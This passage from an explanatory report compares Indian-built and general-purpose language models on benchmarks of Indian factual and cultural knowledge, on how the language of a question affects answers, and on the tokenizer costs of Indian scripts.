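| Gemma 2 2B | 36.8 / 30.6 | 41.2 / 27.5 | 38.5 / 29.6 | 34.2 / 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 / 54.7 | 75.3 / 65.2 | 78.8 / 71.0 | 57.3 / 49.8 |

Qwen2.5-3B is the fairest comparison for PARAM-1 because it is almost the same size. On Ayurveda questions, PARAM-1 scored 6 points higher in Hindi and half a point higher in English. The Ayurveda set has more than 6,000 questions, and the overall averages imply that about 37% are in Hindi, so chance would rarely produce a Hindi gap of more than 3 points.

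PARAM-1's lead probably reflects more knowledge of Ayurveda itself, perhaps from the scanned Hindi books in its corpus. Better Hindi alone can't explain the lead, because PARAM-1 trailed Qwen in Hindi in the other three fields. This is the clearest case in these tests of an Indic-focused model having more knowledge of one subject.

NVIDIA's Hindi model, Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi, led Qwen by nearly 4 points in both agriculture and law in Hindi. In English, Qwen led by 8 points in agriculture and 4 in law. Better command of Hindi is therefore a simpler explanation for the NVIDIA model's lead in Hindi than better knowledge of Indian farming or law. The NVIDIA model also has about a billion more parameters, which may have helped.

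Sarvam-1 did little better than guessing in any field, even in Hindi.

Among the larger models, Navarasa-2.0 scored 0.4 to 2.7 points higher than the untuned Llama-3.1-8B in every field. It scored 6 to 13 points lower than Gemma 2 9B, a newer relative of its base model. These results are ordinary for a model of its size, which adds to the suspicion that SANSKRITI's prompts put it at a disadvantage.

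All these models score far below GPT-4o, which reached 76.49% in law and 59.74% in Ayurveda across both languages. Its weakest field was finance, at 54.97%. More than 10,000 of the finance questions come from categories called problem solving and mathematics, so they are a weak test of local knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is good at mathematics, scored 71.05% in finance but only 52.78% in Ayurveda.

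Ayurveda was also the weakest field for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. Within the four fields, the models did well on cyber law and international finance, which have close equivalents in other countries. They did poorly on seed science and on Panchakarma, a group of Ayurvedic cleansing treatments. They also did poorly on human rights, so not all the weak subjects were specific to India.

### University subjects in Hindi

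*ParamBench* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models on 17,275 questions in Hindi. The questions come from the national exam for university teaching posts and doctoral places, and from the civil service preliminary papers. They cover 21 subjects, from economics to percussion instruments.

Google's Gemma 3 27B came first with 56.4%. Gemma 3 4B led the small models with 40.2%, while Llama 3.2 3B and Sarvam-1 scored around 30%. PARAM-1 averaged 28% across the subjects, barely better than guessing.

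The study tested both Sarvam-M and the model it was built from, Mistral Small 3.1, which allows an unusually fair comparison. The table shows results for selected subjects.

| Subject | Mistral Small 3.1 | Sarvam-M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 52.1 | 45.8 | −6.3 |
| Comparative religion | 65.5 | 60.5 | −5.0 |
| Philosophy | 49.9 | 45.0 | −4.9 |
| Indian culture | 47.2 | 43.4 | −3.8 |
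| Law | 44.0 | 41.9 | −2.1 |
| Economics | 46.1 | 46.4 | +0.3 |
| Education | 55.9 | 56.5 | +0.6 |
| Songs of Rabindranath Tagore | 31.6 | 34.6 | +3.0 |
| Average of all 21 subjects | 50.2 | 48.5 | −1.7 |

Sarvam-M did worse than Mistral in 16 of the 21 subjects. Most of the differences in single subjects could be chance, since a typical subject has only about 830 questions. The average loss of 1.7 points is less likely to be chance, which would usually account for only about 1 point over the whole test. The largest losses were in history, religion and philosophy, where one might have hoped Indian tuning would help.

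In Sarvam AI's own results, by contrast, Sarvam-M has a large lead over Mistral on MILU. The test conditions may explain much of the difference. Maheshwari and colleagues told each model to reply with only the letter of the answer, so Sarvam-M could not write out its reasoning first, which it did for most of its published scores.

No model scored above 37% in any of the four music subjects, although Gemma 3 27B and Llama-3.3-70B scored about 90% in current affairs. These low music scores left the three Indian models in the test plenty of room to do better, but none did so consistently.

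### Literature in smaller languages

The same four researchers also collected exam papers on the literature and linguistics of 11 languages, ranging from Marathi and Gujarati to Dogri, Bodo and Santali. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on these 13,207 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 58%, followed by GPT-5 at 45%, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 43.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 42.7%. Gemma 3 27B, which scored highest on the Hindi questions, averaged 37.3%.

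People are especially likely to write down facts like these in the language concerned, so Indic-focused training should have a good chance of helping. But the team tested no Indian-built models, and Sarvam-30B and Param2 came out too late to be included. The ranking shows large differences between general-purpose models, but not how Indian models compare with them.

The amount of text available in a language did not predict the scores well. FineWeb2 has about 934 million words of Gujarati and only 17 million of Sanskrit, yet Gemini scored 51.7% in Gujarati and 72.4% in Sanskrit. The Sanskrit papers may have been easier. Scholars also write a great deal about Sanskrit literature in English and Hindi, so a model can learn about it without training on much Sanskrit text.

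The researchers separated factual questions from those about grammar and usage. Gemini answered 58% of the factual questions and 69.8% of the linguistic ones correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2 also did better on the linguistic questions, but by a smaller margin. A lack of factual knowledge seems to have limited these two models at least as much as a lack of language knowledge.

### Global and Indian facts in one test

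*BHRAM-IL* asks for short answers to its factual questions rather than offering multiple choice. Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues had a language model write questions from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles on Indian and general subjects. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the questions into Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. They tested 390 general questions and 227 Indian ones in English and each of the four other languages.

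Terdalkar and colleagues report that GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 beat Krutrim-2 on the general questions, but Krutrim-2 did slightly better on the Indian ones. A local advantage would produce this reversal, but the evidence for one is weak. The lead was slight, and the Indian questions are the same 227 facts asked in five languages, so chance could easily produce a difference of several points.

The other Indic-focused model, Navarasa-2.0, did poorly in every category. Only one of the two models showed a local advantage, so it could come from something particular to Krutrim-2.

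The fairest comparison for Krutrim-2 is Mistral-NeMo, which has the same architecture and size. With instructions in English, Krutrim-2 scored 0.49 out of 1 over the whole test and Mistral-NeMo scored 0.35, after allowances for spelling and for answers in the wrong language. With instructions in the language of the question, the gap widened, with scores of 0.48 and 0.25. These totals include arithmetic, logic and putting jumbled words in order, so they show that Krutrim-2 is better in general at such tasks in Indian languages, but they don't isolate what it knows about India.

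Whether the models did better on general or Indian questions depends on the marking. Averaged over models and subjects, the adjusted scores were about 0.41 for general questions and 0.38 for Indian ones, but under strict matching they were 0.09 and 0.11. The models replied in the wrong language more often on the general questions, and strict matching penalised those replies. The general set also contains a section on Indian classical music, so it isn't entirely global.

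### How multiple choice affects the scores

Correcting for blind guesses, as with the Basque scores, gives the share of answers that a model actually knows:

share known = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

By this formula, PARAM-1 could answer about 17% of the Ayurveda questions in Hindi without guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B about 9%. GPT-4o's overall scores correspond to 69% in law and 46% in Ayurveda. These figures are probably too high, because a model that can't answer a question can often still rule out one or two options. A person who asks a chatbot about a crop disease doesn't supply four possible answers, so the model has to produce the right one itself.

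The form of the question can also matter more than the subject. In *ParamBench*, Sarvam-M scored 6.7 points higher than Mistral Small on questions that pair a statement with a reason, and 8.3 points lower on questions that ask for the incorrect statement. Both differences are much larger than the overall gap of 1.7 points. They may reflect how each developer tuned its model to follow instructions.

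Small models are especially sensitive to how a test is set up. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B scored 48% in *SANSKRITI*'s own results, while the untuned version scored 70% when Pundalik and colleagues ran the same test. *ParamBench* compared the text each model produced with the right answer, and Qwen2.5-3B averaged 23% across its subjects, slightly worse than guessing.

Devane and colleagues tested the open models differently, by calculating how likely each model was to produce each option and taking the most likely one as its answer, so a badly formatted reply couldn't lower the score. Qwen got 32% to 34% in Hindi with this method. The questions also differed, but a ranking of small models can evidently change with the method.

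### Public examinations and who wrote the tests

The models may have seen the university exam questions during training. The exam papers used in *ParamBench* and *IndicParam* date from 2012 to 2018, before any of the models finished training, and the examination's official website publishes them with answer keys. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that no earlier benchmarking study had used the questions, but a web crawler could still have collected the papers. Many of the files are scans that need text-recognition software, which makes this less likely but still possible.

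Such contamination could favour either kind of model. Developers of general-purpose models collect more of the web, while Indian developers may seek out exam material. Pundalik and colleagues scanned preparation books for the civil service exam and turned them into tuning examples for PARAM-1. PARAM-1 still scored close to chance on *ParamBench*, which includes civil service papers, so any advantage must have been small. Testing models only on exam papers set after their training ended would be a better safeguard.

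SANSKRITI is unlikely to reveal facts that a model learned only from Indian-language text, because general-purpose models have probably trained on the websites its annotators used.

BharatGen's involvement is another reason for caution. Its team made BhashaBench, and both *ParamBench* and *IndicParam* list it as an affiliation. A developer can favour its own model through its choice of subjects, even without meaning to. PARAM-1 did badly in most of these tests, so there is little sign of this, but its one clear success, in Ayurveda, was in a test that BharatGen designed. An independent team should repeat that comparison before anyone relies on it.

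### Where an advantage appears

Indic-focused models do best in these tests when the questions are in Hindi and the competing models are small. A real advantage in knowledge is most likely in Ayurveda. In agriculture and law, a small lead in Hindi disappears in English, which suggests that it comes from better reading of Hindi questions rather than more knowledge of the subject. Larger Indic-focused models showed no advantage in law either. Sarvam-M scored slightly below the model it was built from in Hindi, and Sarvam-30B scored below Gemma 4 in English.

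Indic-focused models show no advantage on culture in the English tests, perhaps because those tests draw on facts that English websites already cover. Their results for history and religion are no better, even in Hindi. Music and the literature of smaller languages remain difficult for most general-purpose models. Training on more text from those traditions could help, but nobody has yet shown this with an Indian-built model.

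## How the language of the question changes the answer

A model may answer a question about Tamil Nadu correctly in English and wrongly in Tamil. Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues (2025), in *Better To Ask in English?*, give an example from Maharashtra. They asked GPT-4o who edited *Darpan*, the first Marathi newspaper. In English, it correctly named Balshastri Jambhekar and dated the newspaper to 1832. In Marathi, it named someone else and gave the date as 1941.

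A model may answer a question in Tamil or Marathi incorrectly because it never learned the fact. It may also have learned the fact but misinterpret the question or garble the answer, which is a problem of language proficiency. Or it may process the question well enough but fail to retrieve a fact it learned from English text. Knowledge access is how readily a model retrieves a fact in a given language, after accounting for proficiency. A correct answer in English rules out missing knowledge, but not the other two causes.

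### English and 19 Indian languages

The *Darpan* question comes from the first version of IndicQuest, which Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues (2024) described in *L3Cube-IndicQuest*. This version has 200 questions, 40 each on literature, history, geography, politics and economics, though some of the literature questions are about Western books. The team wrote the questions and answers in English, checked them by hand, and then used Google Translate to translate them into 19 Indian languages.

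An LLM judge, Llama-3.1-405B, compared each model's answers with the references and scored them from 1 to 5. On factual accuracy, 5 means the answer agrees with all the reference facts, 3 with about half, and 1 with none. *Better To Ask in English?* reports these accuracy scores for four general-purpose models. Its overall scores are identical to those in the 2024 paper, so the two papers describe one experiment.

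| Model | English | Hindi | Marathi | Nepali | Telugu | Tamil | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.24 | 4.32 | 4.11 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.69 | 3.45 | 3.42 | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.43 | 2.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.35 | 3.28 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 2.86 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.11 | 2.72 | 2.65 | 2.70 | 1.93 | 2.30 | 1.59 |

Rohera and colleagues conclude that asking in English consistently gives better answers, even about India, but their results support this only for the three small models, which scored highest in English and lower in all 19 Indian languages. GPT-4o did slightly better in Hindi than in English, although a difference of 0.08 on 200 questions is probably noise. The team tested GPT-4o in only three languages because of limited resources.

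The lowest scores are doubtful. Each model has identical scores in Odia and Urdu on all six of the judge's measures, which looks like a copying error. On a separate measure, word overlap with the reference answers, Gemma 2 9B scores 0.26 in Odia and 0.51 in Urdu, its second-best Indian language. Urdu is therefore probably not one of the weakest languages, although both papers report that it is. In Bengali, word overlap is close to zero for every model, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama, so the Bengali reference answers may be faulty.

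Mistakes by Google Translate could also have lowered the scores, but they are unlikely to explain most of the loss. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tested models on turning questions in Indian languages into database queries. The models scored 12.2 points lower than in English on the best-translated third of the questions and 11.1 points lower on the worst-translated third.

Newer results make "ask in English" less reliable as general advice. On the second version of IndicQuest, by Jain and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B did better in Hindi than in English. But Sarvam-30B did worse in Hindi than in English, and worse still in Tamil, though the printed Tamil score is doubtful.

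### Losses that have little to do with missing facts

Models lose accuracy in Indian languages even on tasks that require no factual knowledge. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested them on algorithmic problems in English and six other languages, and accuracy fell most in Tamil and Telugu. Gemma 4 31B had the smallest losses on average, which is consistent with its steady scores on IndicQuest.

Supplying the facts doesn't remove the gap between languages. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on questions about a passage included in the prompt. All five did better in English than in the other languages, and the difference was smaller for passages they had probably seen in training.

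Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) propose another cause in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. They argue that a model can often produce the right answer in the second language, but its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Combining several attempts improved knowledge transfer between languages by up to 12 points. This should help little with facts the model never learned. For example, pooling guesses about a Chhattisgarh folk song would rarely produce "Goura geet".

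### Separating proficiency from access

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to measure proficiency and knowledge access separately. They tested 79 models in 13 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Telugu and Nepali, on global and local multiple-choice questions. The global set has 2,058 academic questions that need no local knowledge. The local sets, drawn mostly from regional examinations and similar sources, have 1,000 questions in Hindi, 342 in Bengali, 230 in Nepali and 129 in Telugu. The Hindi questions come from MILU. The Bengali and Nepali questions may not be about India, since both are also national languages of neighbouring countries.

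Each model answered both the global and the local questions in English and in the local language. If a model does worse on global questions in Telugu than in English, that is presumably because its Telugu is weaker. If its score drops less on local questions, Telugu must have some advantage there, which the team attributes to better access to local knowledge.

Percentages are awkward for this comparison because the two sets differ in difficulty, and a rise from 85% to 95% is a bigger achievement than one from 50% to 60%. The team therefore used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

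P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

Each question has one difficulty, and each model has a separate ability for each combination of question type and language. Software finds the values that best fit the recorded answers. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The units are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. Because a question has the same difficulty in both languages, difficulty cancels out when one compares the same model across languages.

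The paper defines three gaps:

global gap = ability on global questions in the local language − ability on them in English

local gap = ability on local questions in the local language − ability on them in English

knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

A negative global or local gap means the model does better in English. A positive knowledge gap means the model does better on local questions asked in the local language than its general weakness in that language would predict.

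### The result for Telugu and Nepali

The table gives the average gaps, with languages grouped by how much digital text and other material they have.

| Languages | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

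For Telugu and Nepali, the subtraction is:

knowledge gap = −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95

If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English, these averages imply that its chance in Telugu or Nepali would be 41% for a global question and 64% for a local one. If the model's weak Telugu lowered its chance equally on both kinds of question, it would be 41% for both. The knowledge gap measures the difference between 41% and 64%.

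English still gives the better raw result, at 70% compared with 64% for Telugu. On this evidence, someone with a question about Andhra Pradesh or Telangana, where most people speak Telugu, is better off asking a typical model in English. A developer might conclude that improving a model's Telugu could bring out local knowledge it already has.

The global gap was negative for every model and language shown in the main results, while the knowledge gap was positive in 98% of cases. The four commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) lost the least on global questions when they switched from English, and they answered most of the local sets better in the local language than in English.

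### Models built or adapted for one language

A model's country of origin also made a difference. The table compares models on the main language spoken where their developers are based.

| Origin and language | Models | Local gap: home models | Local gap: others | Knowledge gap: home models | Knowledge gap: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Chinese | 6 | 1.07 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0.74 |
| UAE, Arabic | 2 | 0.82 | −0.12 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
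| France, French | 3 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1.05 | 0.75 |

Two models from a pan-European project showed no such advantage in knowledge access across French, Polish, Dutch and Greek. Each group has so few models that other differences between developers could explain some of this. Model size could also contribute, since the local gap tends to grow with size and two of the French models in the full sample have more than 100 billion parameters.

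None of the 79 models is Indian-built, so the Indian case remains untested. Sarvam-30B does worse in Hindi than in English on IndicQuest's local questions, but IndicQuest has no matching set of global questions from which to estimate how much of the drop comes from weaker Hindi.

The team also looked at five models, each adapted to a single language. The table shows how far each model's gaps are above or below the average for general-purpose models in that language.

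| Model | Language | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri-8B | Greek | +0.33 | +0.65 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi-7B | Greek | +0.30 | +0.74 | +0.44 |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Polish | +0.25 | +0.64 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind | Persian | +0.34 | +0.18 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2-8B | Arabic | +0.52 | +0.36 | −0.16 |

All five models perform closer than average to their English level on global questions, and better in their own language than in English on local ones. Only the Greek and Polish models have a larger knowledge gap than average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adaptation taught those two models more about their cultures, while it mainly improved the language ability of the Persian and Arabic models.

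The numbers don't fully support that reading. The comparison is with an average of other models rather than with the model each developer started from. Each gap is also a difference between performance in English and in the local language, so it can shrink because the local language improved or because English got worse, and adapted models often lose some of their English ability.

A larger knowledge gap doesn't mean more knowledge, either. In the Basque experiment, Llama 2 70B's knowledge gap, calculated in log-odds directly from the published scores, fell from about 0.60 before Basque training to 0.17 afterwards, even though the model had learned many more facts about the Basque Country. It could recall them in English too, so Basque no longer had much of an advantage. The Persian and Arabic models may likewise have learned local facts that they can also recall in English.

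### Could translation or guessing produce the knowledge gap?

The Rasch calculation assumes that translation leaves a question's difficulty unchanged. This matters because the two sets went through translation in opposite directions. The global questions started in English and had to be put into Telugu. The local ones started in Telugu, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes any question a little harder, it lowers the Telugu score on global questions and the English score on local ones, and both errors enlarge the knowledge gap. With *t* for the added difficulty:

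measured knowledge gap = true knowledge gap + 2*t*

*t* would have to be about 0.48 to account for all of the 0.95. A value that large would cut a 70% chance of a right answer to 59%.

Native speakers rated the English translations. They found serious errors in none of the Telugu questions, 1.6% of the Hindi ones, 2.3% of the Bengali and 7% of the Nepali, and the team kept only the translations with the top rating. But a faithful translation can still be easier or harder than the original. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) cites research on aptitude tests for people, in which translation changed the questions' linguistic difficulty and cultural familiarity.

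Models' scores also depend on the style of the translation. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 models scored 4.1 points below their English level on questions translated by people, but only 0.6 points below on questions translated by a language model. The two groups contained different tasks, but a check on identical questions confirmed that translation explained part of the difference, probably because machine translations stay closer to the English wording.

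Effects of this size are well below 11 points, so translation probably explains only part of the knowledge gap. If Claude's English is especially easy for models to process, translation would have raised their English scores on the local questions and made the gap look too small.

Guessing is a more serious worry for the weaker models, because the Rasch model makes no allowance for lucky answers to four-option questions. Suppose a model knows two-thirds of the global answers and one-third of the local ones in English, and half of each slip away when the questions are in Telugu:

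| Questions | Score in English | Score in Telugu | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 75% | 50% | −1.10 |
| Local | 50% | 37.5% | −0.51 |

The knowledge gap is 0.59, even though the model lost the same proportion of its answers in both sets when the questions switched to Telugu. This happens because lucky guesses hide more of the loss on the harder set. The bias arises only if the local questions are harder. The team dropped models that scored 35% or less on any set, but a model scoring 40% is still mostly guessing.

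Guessing cannot explain why the commercial models did better in the local language than in English, so their results are stronger evidence for a real local-language advantage than the weaker models' large knowledge gaps are. However, the translation of the local questions into English could have contributed to the difference.

Multiple choice also doesn't test whether a model can write its answer in Telugu, which a user would expect it to do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test open-ended answers. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested them in a Nigerian language and found that good multiple-choice scores did not carry over. Models can also fail in ways specific to writing. For example, *PolyFact* (2026) describes models that retrieve the right answer and then give it in English.

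### When the language changes the advice

When a question has no single right answer, the language it is asked in can change what the answer is about. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice that mentioned no country, on subjects such as health, business and education. They gave these requests to five models in English, Hindi and four other languages, ten times each, and an LLM judge scored the replies out of 5.

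Replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some replies between the two languages. English replies translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi replies translated into English, so the Hindi replies had weaker content.

Two of the models, Sarvam-M and Mistral's Magistral, come from the same base model. Sarvam-M scored highest in English and Hindi, while Magistral scored highest in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Tuning can evidently improve a model's answers in a chosen language, although these scores measure the quality of advice rather than factual recall.

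The researchers then translated all the replies into English and asked a judge which of six cultures each one reflected. In most cases, the judge picked the culture associated with the language of the question. A model asked how to start a business may give advice for India if the question is in Hindi, but for the United States if it is in English. Answers in English tend to be better, so an Indian who asks in English for that reason may get a well-written answer for the wrong country. Naming the country or state in the question is an easy precaution.

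Jain and Chopra also translated more than 750 factual questions about 29 regions and gave them to one model, Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy on questions about a given country varied far more with the language of the question than with the addition of random text. They suspect that accuracy depends on how much text about a culture the training data contains in each language. The result is worth testing on other models, but one model is too few to establish a general rule.

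### Translating the question into English first

If a model has learned facts that it can't produce in Hindi, translating each question into English before it answers could help. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in 18 Indian languages with IndicKLAR, their set of 2,619 questions about global facts, such as the official language of the Kingdom of Sicily. The table shows the accuracy of three models when they answered directly and when they wrote out an English translation along with the answer.

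| Model | English | Hindi: direct | Hindi: translated | Tamil: direct | Tamil: translated | Telugu: direct | Telugu: translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 59.2 | 82.5 | 44.0 | 72.9 | 50.9 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.0 | 71.9 | 87.3 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 74.5 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.0 | 52.3 | 84.9 | 39.2 | 68.9 | 51.5 | 79.1 |

Translation may not explain all of these large gains. Gemma's translated scores are higher than its score on the English originals, even though translating a question shouldn't add knowledge. At least one of the translation prompts gave the model a list of possible answers, while the simplest direct prompt did not. If the direct scores come from that simpler prompt, the list accounts for some of the improvement.

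The team's results with mixed language are easier to interpret. Many Indians put English words into Hindi or Tamil sentences, and the researchers rewrote their questions in this way for 11 languages. Without any special prompting, the three larger models scored within about 5 points of their English results on average. Sarvam-1, the only Indic-focused model in the study, showed a similar pattern. It scored 43.9% in Hindi, 51.6% in Tamil and 59.6% in Telugu, but about 73% in all three with English words mixed in, close to its 73.7% in English. So even a model trained largely on Indian languages can answer questions about global facts more accurately when they include English words.

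Writing the Indian-language question in Latin letters helped much less, so the script is only part of the difficulty. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B did better with English names in an Indian-language sentence than with Indian-language names in an English sentence. Recognising the name seems to be a large part of the problem, which would make sense if the model stored the fact under the English name.

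How well translation works depends on the translator, however. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, lost 8 points in both Hindi and Tamil when it had to translate as well as answer. Larger models also lose some accuracy in translation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model correctly judged 18% of claims in Romanian, 51% after machine translation into English, and 80% of claims written in English.

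Translating a question into English helps less when the question is about India. It makes the model more likely to recall facts it learned in English, but a fact it saw only in Kannada may be easier to recall in Kannada. Zhang and colleagues found that asking local questions in English rather than the local language helped the average model in Telugu and Nepali, made almost no difference in the group that includes Hindi, and often hurt the strongest models. Native speakers had checked those English versions. Automatic translations of live questions don't get that check, and errors are most likely in the names of local songs, dishes and rituals, which are often what the question is about.

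## What an Indian-built model gives up and saves outside factual recall

A bank choosing a model for its helpline also cares how well the model reasons, how natural its Tamil sounds, how quickly it replies and what it costs. An Indian-built model could recall fewer facts about India than Gemma 4 and still suit the helpline better.

### Reasoning and science

In August 2026 Agarwal and Jain compared published scores for Sarvam-105B with those of four leading foreign models and three mid-sized ones. They ran no tests themselves. The table gives the best score in each group.

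| Test | Sarvam-105B | Best mid-sized model | Best leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7 | not reported | 91.6 (Claude Opus 5) |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.7 | 87.2 (Inkling) | 94.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 11.2 | 46.0 (Inkling) | 64.7 (Claude Opus 5) |
| BrowseComp | 49.5 | 77.1 (Inkling) | 91.2 (Kimi K3) |

MMLU-Pro has hard academic questions, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. Specialists wrote Humanity's Last Exam to test the limits of expert knowledge. "With tools" means a model may, for example, search the web or run code. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts online.

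The differences are large in practice. Sarvam-105B gets about 21% of the GPQA Diamond questions wrong, and GPT-5.6 Sol gets 6% wrong.

The gap on Humanity's Last Exam may be exaggerated, though. In its release post, Sarvam AI marks tool use for a mathematics test but not for the 11.2. Four older, larger models in the same row score between 8.5 and 14.3. If the 11.2 is a score without tools, it should not be compared with the 64.7.

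Sarvam-105B looks strongest on MMLU (90.6) and MATH-500 (98.6), a set of competition mathematics problems. Leading developers no longer report scores on either test, and Agarwal and Jain point out that the best models now score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

### How much the regional focus costs

These gaps combine the effects of regional focus, size, budget and release date. Even the "mid-sized" Inkling has about 975 billion parameters, nine times as many as Sarvam-105B, and 41 billion active parameters, four times as many.

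Sarvam-105B trails the leading models but matches general-purpose models closer to its own size. Sarvam AI compared it with three models from 2025 that have roughly 80 to 120 billion parameters. They scored 80.8 to 82.7 on MMLU-Pro and 75.0 to 80.1 on GPQA Diamond, and Sarvam-105B falls inside both ranges. One of the three, Qwen3-Next, has only about 3 billion active parameters and still scored a point higher than Sarvam-105B on MMLU-Pro, so a low active count cannot explain much of the gap to the leading models. Sarvam AI attributes that gap to other companies' larger computing clusters and budgets, which is plausible but also convenient for the company.

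Newer general-purpose models of similar size are harder to match. Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* presents another Indian-built model, with 26.3 billion parameters, and compares it with seven others on benchmarks including MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | MILU (Indian examinations) |
|---|---|---|
| EKA-1 | 80.5 | 49.9 |
| Sarvam-30B | 69.9 | 48.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 83.0 | 45.0 |
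| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 89.4 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 91.9 | 57.4 |

Sarvam-30B trails Gemma by 21 points on the Indian examinations and by 20 on the general questions. If it had traded general ability for Indian ability, the gap should be smaller on the Indian examinations, so it looks more like a weaker model overall. However, Soket AI competes with Sarvam AI, and the HumanEval programming score it reports for Sarvam-30B is 7 points below the one Sarvam AI published, so the test settings may have lowered Sarvam-30B's scores.

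Gnani.AI's adapted Nemotron gives the most direct estimate of what a model loses through regional focus. Raj and colleagues report that the released version gained 5.2 points on a combined measure of Indian-language ability and lost 1.7 on English. An unreleased version with more Indian-language training gained 14.6 and lost 5.4. These losses are small compared with the 15-point gap on GPQA Diamond, most of which probably comes from differences in money, scale and time.

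### The November 2026 update

On 22 November 2026 Sarvam AI released new weights called Sarvam-105B-1711. The company places the model in the "Flash-Lite" class, named after Google's small, cheap models, and so no longer invites comparison with the leading models.

Sarvam AI's documentation page for the model, *Sarvam-105B*, confirms the new weights but still lists the benchmark scores from March. The new scores come from press reports of the company's internal tests. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026) reports that the model's average on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9. *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala) cites a user's comparison in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averages 74.0 on the same tests and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averages 66.3.

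The Indian-language score rose from 30.1 to 79.1. A score of 30.1 is strangely low for a model that, by the company's earlier account, won 90% of comparisons in Indian languages, so the two tests evidently measure different things. The documentation still lists 12 trillion tokens of pretraining, so the update probably changed how the model follows instructions and uses tools more than what it knows. None of these scores measures recall of facts about India.

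The new version is also easier to run. Sarvam AI offers a 65-gigabyte compressed copy that fits on one 96-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU). *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's claim that it doubled the number of tokens the model generates per second on a single GPU.

### Why Indian scripts take more tokens

One argument for an Indian-built model is its tokenizer. In the usual text encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a character in most Indian scripts takes three. To build a typical tokenizer, developers start with single bytes as tokens and run software over a large sample of text. The software repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens into a new one until the vocabulary is full. Common English words soon become single tokens. A script that hardly appears in the sample may get no tokens of its own, in which case each character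 takes three tokens.

Shravan (2026) found in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* that the tokenizer Sarvam-M inherited from Mistral has no tokens for the Odia script in its vocabulary of 131,072. It splits a 37-character Odia sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state" into 99 tokens. Shravan's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of the same size, splits it into 21.

The standard measure is:

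tokens per word = total tokens ÷ total words separated by spaces

Shravan applied it to 2,009 sentences translated into each language. The last column averages 11 Indian languages.

| Tokenizer | English | Hindi | Tamil | Telugu | Odia | Indian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 2.32 | 1.97 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 2.83 | 4.83 | 2.70 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.22 | 1.64 | 3.15 | 3.05 | 6.79 | 3.10 |
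| Sarvam-M (Mistral) | 1.27 | 1.94 | 3.59 | 3.70 | 18.18 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3 | 1.26 | 4.75 | 10.00 | 11.35 | 13.60 | 9.36 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.24 | 2.67 | 12.28 | 13.23 | 16.78 | 10.43 |

The figures are best compared within a column, because one Tamil word often carries the meaning of several English words. Even a good tokenizer therefore needs more tokens per word in Tamil.

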